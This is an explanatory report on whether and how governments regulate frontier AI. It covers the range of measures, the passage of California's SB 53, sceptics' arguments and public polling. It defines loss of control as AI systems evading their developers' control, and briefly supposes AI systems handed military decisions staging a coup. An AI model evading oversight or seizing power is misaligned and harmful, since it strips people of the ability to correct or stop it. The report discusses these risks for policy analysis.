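# Will governments regulate AI when politicians doubt it is worthwhile, and what makes such regulation credible?

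## What are governments being asked to do, and what would count as success?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, a loose collection of researchers, campaign groups, legislators and some of these companies has asked governments to regulate the models because of the worst harms they might cause. For example, a new act in the American state of Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no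 meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This last danger is usually called loss of control, which means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.

Whether a rule is adopted depends on political actors, meaning anyone whose decision can advance or block it, from a committee member to a president. Their interest in regulating AI has risen and fallen. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2023 OpenAI was openly asking for licensing of powerful models and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. When the series reached Paris in early 2025, it was called the "AI Action Summit", and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Jess Whittlestone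 of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, discussed the decline in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, published in November 2025. She listed changes of government, more urgent business, and a stronger sense of competition over AI as possible causes, without ranking them. She also thought that a startling new capability or a public failure might revive interest. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and a White House that had opposed regulation began to intervene company by company, without clear rules, as Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that June.

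### The range of measures

The proposals run roughly from weak to strong.

| Measure | What it requires of a company |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep promises made in public, with no legal penalty for breaking them |
| Published safety framework | Write down how it assesses and reduces severe risks, publish the document and follow it |
| Incident reporting | Tell a public authority, within a fixed time, that something dangerous has happened |
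| Independent audit | Let a qualified outsider check its safety practices |
| Testing before release | Give government or other outside testers access to a model before the public gets it |
| Licensing | Obtain official permission before releasing a model or, in stricter versions, training one |
| Pause | Stop developing more capable models for a set time or until some condition holds |

The order is only rough, because a promise can be demanding without being binding. In May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to end research and development on AI products whose risks they could not mitigate. On paper that is a conditional halt, which is at the bottom of the table, but the companies made it as a pledge, which is at the top.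 The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is similar. It is one page long and provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but President Trump described it only as "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Most lawmakers have settled on published safety frameworks. CSIS compared nine schemes (six American state bills, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic) and found four duties in all of them: have a safety framework, assess risks, mitigate them and publish the framework. Legislators repeatedly dropped stronger measures. One early California bill included a power to shut models down, but none of the newer state bills do. New York's legislators removed a ban on deploying high-risk models from their bill.

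The effect of an incident-reporting rule depends almost entirely on how it defines an incident. Illinois gives a company 72 hours to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, has no such condition, so either would count as an incident even if no one was hurt.

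Audits come in two kinds. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that under the Illinois law, an outsider confirms that a company complies with its own standards. This weaker kind is easy to overrate, because a company with an undemanding framework could pass. The FRONTIER Act includes that check and adds another for the very largest developers. Federally licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's framework and practices are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

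A government can require AI models to be tested before release without having the power to block the release, though such testing is often mistaken for licensing. Several companies already give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, early access to their systems. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make such access compulsory, but it would not let the government forbid a release or force a company to fix what the testers found, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers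 to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Deploying a model without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day, but nothing in the text makes release depend on the test result.

Licensing closes that gap because an official can refuse a license. The United States has no licensing statute for AI, but something close to licensing happened in the summer of 2026. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and released it widely only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, regards this as de facto government approval.

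### Who is asking

Advocates want different things from governments. At the modest end are the groups behind California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, lists them as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They mainly won disclosure measures, including frameworks, reports and protection for whistleblowers. The best case for starting with disclosure is partly that it produces information. In a discussion under the post *Best practices already exist* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one participant argued that evaluations and incident reports "generate the data on whether we're on track or not", but granted that modest measures might not be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

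Others want outside checks that can be enforced. Tech Monitor reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul pledges but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, publicised the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as a way to manage advanced AI through federal oversight. A year later, the group's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) made a more basic request, urging the president to publish the voluntary testing framework that his administration was keeping confidential.

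The most far-reaching demand is to stop development, at least for a while. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Alongside the letter, it proposed less drastic measures, which the forum post *FLI report policymaking in the pause* lists as compulsory audits, control over access to computing power, national AI agencies, and liability for harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill as a first step but objects that it does not require disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally. This objection follows from MIRI's aim, because a check at release is early enough if the danger is criminals misusing a released model, but may be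 too late if the danger is the model itself.

AI companies support measures at several points on this range, and some support more than one. Anthropic has proposed a transparency law and signed the White House accord, which its chief executive called only "a start". It has also argued that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

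### Veto points: one bill's path

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking where one person or body can stop a proposal. American legislatures have many, and SB 53 shows how they work.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on January 7, 2025. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53*, a legislative tracker, records committee approvals on March 26, April 9 and May 23, and passage by the full Senate on May 28. A majority against the bill at any of these stages could have ended it. The Assembly, the second chamber, then changed the bill substantially. Its caption in the Senate had concerned whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing platform. On September 5, Assembly amendments added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency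 law for frontier models* reported final votes of 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly.

SB 53 still needed the approval of Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it on September 29, 2025. His signature was not guaranteed. A year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator that had also passed both chambers (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025).

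A veto point can weaken a bill even when nobody uses it, because sponsors make concessions in advance to get past it. In July 2025, for instance, legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53, but they removed it before the final text. CSIS attributes the fragility of such clauses to industry opposition.

A bill can fail without a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in the US Senate on the day Newsom signed SB 53. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and in June 2026 that referral was still the latest action listed on LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill. Even if both chambers passed it, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015).

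### Three outcomes

Adopting a rule, putting it into operation and changing what companies do are different outcomes that can be years apart. Advocates tend to celebrate the first, when a governor signs a bill.

Anyone measuring success by the number of laws passed would have counted Illinois as a success in the autumn of 2026, before its law required companies to do anything. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, but it takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin only in 2028, and the first public report on incidents is due in 2029.

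Voluntary schemes have the same gap. On December 3, 2026, more than two months after the accord, the White House announced dates for carrying it out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January.

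The third outcome is the one that matters for safety and the hardest to show. CSIS collected several outside ratings of the companies, and the scores are low. One tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI rated the maturity of risk management at companies that had published safety frameworks, and the highest score was 34 percent. The raters chose their own criteria, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are still evidence that a company can sign a pledge, publish a safety framework and go on managing risk badly.

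Companies also sometimes act responsibly when no rule requires it. Anthropic held Mythos back in April 2026, but CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to do so, and another company might have released the model. Good conduct is therefore weak evidence that a rule works, especially for the state laws, because the measures that passed were mostly ones the leading companies already practised. To show that a law changed anything, one would need to find a company doing something costly that it would otherwise have skipped.

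### Two senses of "credible"

Suppose a town sets a limit of 20 miles an hour outside a primary school and installs a speed camera. Most drivers slow down because they see the point of the limit and have noticed the camera. Without the camera, the limit would still seem sensible, but people who were late for work would do 35. If the town put the same limit and a camera on a straight, empty road, drivers would obey the limit but resent it, and they would vote for a councillor who promised to scrap it.

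Regulation needs to be credible in both value and force. It is credible in value if sceptics can see reason to adopt it, and credible in force if companies expect the government to enforce it and keep it. Credibility in value matters most when a doubtful governor or committee chair could block a bill. Credibility in force matters after the bill passes, when companies decide whether to prepare for it. A developer that spends money now on preparing for an Illinois audit in 2028 is guessing that the law will still be in force, while the White House presses Congress for preemption, a federal rule that would override state laws like it.

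## Why do political actors doubt that AI regulation is worth having?

As prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation. Two years later he said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", according to Mint. He was pleased that companies such as OpenAI voluntarily let security researchers in London test their models for potential harms, and he saw no need for a law while they did so. Unlike Sunak, JD Vance dismissed the worry itself, saying in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Fortune.

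The two men gave the same answer for different reasons. A politician who does not believe in the risk needs evidence about AI, but more alarming evidence may not persuade one who accepts the risk and doubts the remedy. He needs a better remedy. People who doubt the remedy mostly fear that early rules will be wrong and hard to remove, that large AI companies will turn the rules to their advantage, or that governments cannot or will not regulate well. Fear of losing to China intensifies each worry.

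### Is the danger real?

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, likens the fear of extinction from AI to the alarm over the pandemic. A more common suspicion is that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, rejects that explanation but remains doubtful. He thinks the insiders who warn of superintelligence are sincere, but he does not think their sincerity gives anyone else a reason to agree. He says nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear reasoning that has long worried about superintelligence. If he is right about the overlap, a hundred warnings from inside the companies are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent ones.

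Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation and the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has a more substantial argument. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 percent or more, but thought it unlikely that a model would go rogue and turn on humanity. He argued that an AI seeking power would have better options than violence, because the most successful conquerors of modern times are businesses. He also expects the physical world to slow AI's effects. For example, the American military struggles to adopt AI at all, and some of its nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s.

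This is less reassuring than it sounds. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that competition might push governments to hand military decisions to AI systems, which could then stage a coup without any uprising. Ball replied that a democratic leader would have no incentive to allow this, but found autocracies harder to predict. He also granted that it would be hard to tell whether researchers had made AI reliably share human aims, because the systems would be creating a great deal of wealth either way. If so, years of prosperity would not show that people were still in control.

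The companies' own admissions are a better answer to the charge of hype. In The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill thought we should pay attention when companies admit to releasing powerful models they do not fully understand and cannot control. A company that only wanted to advertise could boast of its model's power without admitting a lack of control, an admission that invites lawsuits and regulation. Thornhill added that a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said these companies do not take safety seriously enough. These former employees are not trying to sell a model, though they may hold grudges or share the beliefs Karpf describes.

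Some of the danger is also no longer speculative. After Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, Ball's own institute, the Foundation for American Innovation, published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026). Ball had already mocked the idea of leaving misuse to the courts, since victims of an engineered pandemic would have to sue the terrorists.

The objection that AI risks are speculative is weak for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because outsiders can test what a model can do. It is stronger for loss of control, where the evidence is less direct and many of the people giving warnings draw on the same books. Someone who thinks loss of control is far-fetched can still support testing and incident reports because of hackers and terrorists, but has little reason to support a pause in AI development.

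### Ball's lock-in argument

Ball's main objection to ambitious regulation is that it "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices narrow later ones. His example was open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He came into AI policy to defend them because he feared that a few companies would otherwise become overwhelmingly powerful. A safety law that made releasing them legally risky might remove one of the few checks on that power. But he was also willing to consider that open-source models are terrible, because he thinks nobody knows enough about the technology yet to say.

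How future models will learn is just as uncertain. Developers might give them an enormous working memory, so that a model can use more information while its weights stay the same. In that case, Ball thinks, regulation would not need to change much. But developers might instead build models that update their own weights as they work. A regulator who tested such a model in March would then know little about the version people were using in June. A law based on a single test before release would therefore miss much of the danger from models that update themselves, although it would suit those with fixed weights.

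An article in Lawfare argues that legislators are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that mistaken laws outlast the technology they were meant to govern. It recommends limiting how long a rule lasts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the assumption that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, an assumption it traces from the printing press to generative AI.

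Ball supports early government action against some threats. He approves of preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption, because researchers know what the threat is and what would fix it. He also wants governments to build up defences against biological and cyber attacks. But he objects to governing AI systems as a whole before anyone understands what they will become.

Wiblin replied that a government that waits until the last moment may act too late. Rules passed a little early give officials time to practise and correct their mistakes. And since AI keeps changing, Ball may never get the clear view he is waiting for. *Radical Optionality* adds that the institutions needed to govern AI take a long time to build, so a government may have to start building them before it knows exactly what they will do.

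Another problem with waiting is that it does not rule out hasty laws. Thornhill warned that a disaster could set off a public backlash and regulatory overreaction. If Ball fears badly drafted rules, he should fear them most in the weeks after a disaster. Something milder happened in 2026 without a disaster, when a government that had put off legislating ended up improvising, and Ball liked the results no better. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* records that he was "fairly confident" that the executive order on AI President Trump signed in June was a mistake. Ball also objected to the release delays that Washington was imposing on new models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, he argued that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn back their costs before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that time.

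### How likely is catastrophe?

Wiblin remarked that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is often how plausible they find loss of control. Some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe without an early rule, *r* the share of that risk which the rule would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happened, and *C* the cost of being stuck with a bad rule. Acting early is worthwhile if

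*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Two politicians can agree on every clause of a bill and still vote differently because they disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the bill would remove a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent thinks the bill lowers it by two percentage points, and might put up with a lot of bad law in exchange. Someone who puts it at 0.1 percent thinks the bill lowers it by a hundredth of a point, so slower medical research or a less competitive market could easily outweigh that benefit.

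But the dispute is only partly about *p*. Ball's deeper worry is that a bad rule could help bring about the world it was meant to prevent, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands. In that case *r* is negative, and a higher estimate of the danger makes the rule look worse. In a debate that Shapira hosted, the physicist Max Tegmark argued for banning the development of superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was a consensus that it would be safe. Ball completely disagreed. Even if he came to think catastrophe was more likely, he would still have to believe that the ban reduced the risk before he supported it.

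They may also disagree about how sure one has to be to justify a policy. Ball will bet his own money on his view of the future, but he thinks 60 or 70 percent confidence is too little for a policy that affects many people. Wiblin compared this to a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients and would choose another for himself. Most people also insure their houses against fire, even though they think a fire is very unlikely. But homeowners can cancel their insurance the next year, while Ball complains that regulations never get repealed.

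Ball himself later supported a bill to regulate AI. When California's SB 1047 appeared in 2024, he attacked it in an article called "California's effort to strangle AI". He thought its liability provisions were premature, and he disliked its use of a fixed amount of computing power to decide which models it covered. Amendments brought him closer to supporting it. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that very capable systems were coming soon. In 2025 he supported SB 53, although it also used a computing threshold.

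Lock-in is therefore a good reason to be wary of licensing systems and of technical thresholds written into statute, but it is a weak argument against a duty to report incidents. Such a duty produces the knowledge that Ball says is missing, and a legislature can repeal it without dismantling an industry. Ball correctly observed that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented, but roughly a year without a rare event is very little evidence of how rare it is.

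### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many American states once banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The economist Bruce Yandle used this example to explain how regulation can serve an industry even when the regulation's most visible supporters are sincere and do not conspire with the industry.

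The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. In its account, advocates persuade legislators that AI is dangerous. The legislators know little about the technology, so they ask company experts to help with drafting, and the experts steer them towards rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. The start-ups fall behind, and the large companies can charge more. This is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are bent to serve the industry instead of the public.

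R Street also argues that the companies would want this because their market is unusually competitive. Five or six companies have taken turns at the technological frontier, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A company facing that competition might well welcome a law that slowed its rivals. R Street would rather leave safety to private bodies such as insurers and standards organisations, which would compete to offer credible assurance. It cites credit-rating agencies as a model, an awkward choice because before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave their highest ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

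Whether AI companies do seek strict rules to keep out competitors is partly a factual question. Wei, Ezell and colleagues put it to policy experts in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper presented at the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. In January and February of that year, they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them American. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each 40- to 60-minute interview, the interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

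Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of what R Street describes. Companies using policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One expert said that regulatory barriers made no difference when a single training run cost a billion dollars. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which includes warning legislators that regulation will lose the race with China. Thirteen cited direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

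Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often those things happen. Some answers are also out of date. One expert argued that companies had not yet commercialised their products and so were probably not trying to keep out rivals, but that reasoning no longer holds.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves. The other 75 were sampled from 181 Reuters stories, filtered by title keywords and checked for relevance, from the months around the EU's AI Act negotiations and the summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Two people read each article separately and discussed their disagreements. They found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. In 49 articles they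 also found an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape.

The count of 249 shows that news reports contain many examples of companies resisting rules, which fits what the interviewed experts feared. It does not measure how much capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to do so. Their list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining about unfair rules and ignoring existing law. Wei and colleagues count something as capture only if industry influence helped bring about a policy that harms the public interest, so a company that merely broke copyright law would not qualify. The labelling was also difficult. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results depended heavily on which articles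 they read, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

R Street's theory is still somewhat plausible in one form, which a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. A large company may ask lawmakers to require what it already does, which costs it nothing and forces its competitors to catch up. The state laws on frontier AI look a little like this, since they mostly wrote down existing practice. But the new Illinois duties fall on large developers, not on the start-ups that R Street expects regulation to crush. A legislator who is worried about capture can check who has to comply with a bill and who is exempt. They should also check whether companies have removed the clauses that would have cost them something, because a law can also serve incumbents by being too weak.

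### Can governments do it well?

Even an honest government might not be able to regulate AI well. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, tells AI leaders to look for solutions among themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, explains at greater length why politicians might fail. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, accepts that concern about AI is legitimate. He does not object to regulating how people use it in hiring, lending or medicine, but he criticizes attempts to control the development of more capable models.

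Koonin expects an international agreement to restrain AI to fail for three reasons. Inspectors cannot easily detect AI development, countries abandon agreements that put them at a disadvantage, and restraint would meet opposition at home. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing much that their citizens would miss, but restraining AI could mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, larger harvests and faster research. The opponents would include oncologists and farmers, and Koonin doubts that any administration could hold out against them for long.

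He also argues against a more sophisticated proposal, to supervise AI companies the way examiners supervise banks. Bank examiners have power because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Koonin argues that an AI company needs none of these from the government, and that it could move abroad or release its models openly if it found supervision intolerable.

That last claim is doubtful. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and companies that depend on data centres costing tens of billions of dollars cannot simply leave. A few weeks of cooperation suggest that Washington has more leverage than Koonin allows, though they do not prove that companies would accept permanent supervision.

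The argument about oncologists and farmers is strongest against a long pause and much weaker against a requirement to publish a safety framework, which would take nothing away from either group. Koonin seems to agree, because he recommends considerable regulation. He would make frontier companies in the United States keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. He also sees merit in letting that body require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis, which goes further than Senator Warner's testing bill. Koonin warns that such duties can decay into "compliance theater", as might happen with an audit that checks a company only against its own standards.

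Even a government that can regulate AI may not want to. The Financial Times column *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake* predicted this in April 2026. It argued, largely from history, that companies fight every attempt at regulation and usually win. Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, yet companies went on selling fossil fuels and cigarettes. The column also argued that voters are not pushing politicians to act, noting that in the previous month people had searched for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, only a third as often as for the footballer Mo Salah. It added that outsiders understand AI so poorly that the loudest warnings come from the people building it.

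These examples show that governments act late, not that they never act. Many countries now tax and restrict cigarettes, and the column concedes that governments are starting to regulate social media for children. Acting late is a serious problem if the harm is irreversible, but it still leaves advocates something to work for. The comparison with Salah is weak evidence, because people can worry about AI without looking up an executive.

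The forecast has had a mixed record since. Illinois passed its law three months later, and the White House began to intervene because Mythos could hack. Opinion among economic commentators also moved towards regulation. In June, *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (Wolf, 2026) called for an agreement between the United States and China, and in September *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (The Irish Times, 2026) argued that slowing innovation would be hard but right. A narrower version of the forecast may still hold: governments act on AI when it threatens something they already protect, such as banks and power stations, but are slower to act on loss of control.

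### Different arguments for different doubters

Some politicians reject warnings about AI before considering the evidence. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) describes how talk of AI risk sounded to American conservatives who had resented pandemic restrictions. To them, President Biden's executive order on AI looked like another attempt to over-regulate daily life, and warnings of "existential risk" reminded them of climate activists. Another open letter about extinction may confirm their suspicion. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary on Mythos instead began with software that banks, power plants and armed forces use every day, and concluded in favour of some regulation.

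People who already accept the risk may be persuaded more by what a bill says than by further argument about the risk. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 after a new model changed his view of the timing. SB 53 also did less, and he had come to a better understanding with the people behind SB 1047. It is unclear which of these changes was decisive. R Street would still rather leave safety to private bodies, but some other free-market sceptics seem open to limited regulation. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Londono (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that any AI bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and saw an opening for light-touch regulation that addressed the core concerns.

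Sunak's position has a different weakness: it relies on companies continuing to volunteer their models for testing. When the columnist asked what would happen if they stopped, he replied that things had not reached that point. An if-then rule, whose duties begin only when a stated condition is met, would suit his position. Parliament could make testing compulsory for any company that withdrew from the voluntary scheme. If Sunak was right that companies would keep cooperating, the law would impose no duties on them.

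## Does public concern move governments?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want more AI regulation, but AI usually comes near the bottom when pollsters ask them to rank it against other problems. The *Financial Times* column that predicted governments would not regulate AI for safety's sake was therefore half right when it partly blamed voters for not pushing for it.

### What people say when asked

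In a Reuters/Ipsos poll conducted over six days ending on October 5, 2026, most American registered voters wanted new rules for AI and thought that neither President Trump's administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), says that 57 percent of voters, including a third of Republicans, faulted the administration for this, and 54 percent faulted Congress. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

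The public is less settled on who should regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a poll for the Harvard Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it. An AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found that Americans have little confidence in either party's handling of AI, so the word "bipartisan" probably raised support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry. The 74 percent is therefore good evidence that voters want somebody to oversee AI companies, but weaker evidence that they want a new agency. GovAI's overview of such research, *What does the public think about AI*, warns that results depend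 heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they ask and when.

Most of these questions mention no drawback to regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, is a partial exception. It found that 86 percent of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent would not. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent chose slowing down. But slower development is hardly a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast, as 64 percent did in the AP-NORC poll. Nobody asked respondents whether they would give up the cancer diagnoses and larger harvests that Koonin expects voters to miss.

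Advocates and parties also pay for polls, and their wording needs more scrutiny. In June 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI 2026), an advocacy group, asked about government testing of new models. It first told respondents that the tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which makes testing hard to oppose. Navigator, a progressive project that advises Democrats on messaging, found 66 percent in favour of more regulation and 12 percent in favour of less.

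But pollsters with no stake in the matter get similar majorities. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which recruits its panel at random instead of relying on volunteers, surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Nearly two-thirds said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### A seven-country experiment

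People who agree that AI needs regulation may want different things from it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to find out what people want by making them choose. They had a survey company question 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Quotas matched each sample to the country's population by age, gender and education.

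Respondents first rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

Each person then compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare. A proposal had three features:

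- its purpose, which was either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation
- its authors, who were either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, which was either national or international

The software assigned these features at random, so if people chose safety proposals more often, the reason had to be the safety purpose and not something else that tends to go with it. Before each set of choices, people read a short text that gave about equal space to the benefits and risks of AI. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

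A proposal's purpose affected people's choices most. They chose proposals with a safety purpose 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation purpose, roughly 56 percent of the time compared with 44. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs. These figures suggest that people chose safety about 60 percent of the time when the purposes differed. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Even the less popular options got average ratings above the midpoint.

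The smaller preferences also varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Respondents in five countries favored international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans were indifferent. The preference for safety appeared nearly everywhere, though in China it was too weak to rule out chance.

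People's preferences among the designs depended on whether they saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally, while left-right ideology made no difference. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to keep AI out of party politics, although politicians have had less time to divide the public over AI than over climate change.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from what the public wants, including the American public. Their experiment supports this with respect to purpose and authority. But its 60 to 40 margin is much narrower than the 86 percent in the Quinnipiac poll, probably because the experiment made people give something up. The proposals also did not state a cost or mention frontier models. Someone who wants safety rules for police software may have no opinion about what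 OpenAI should do before a release.

### Near the bottom of the list

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them to think about it. Polls about a single subject measure it badly because they prompt people to think about that subject. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reported a Fox News poll from May in which 77 percent of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but the question did not ask them to compare AI with other issues.

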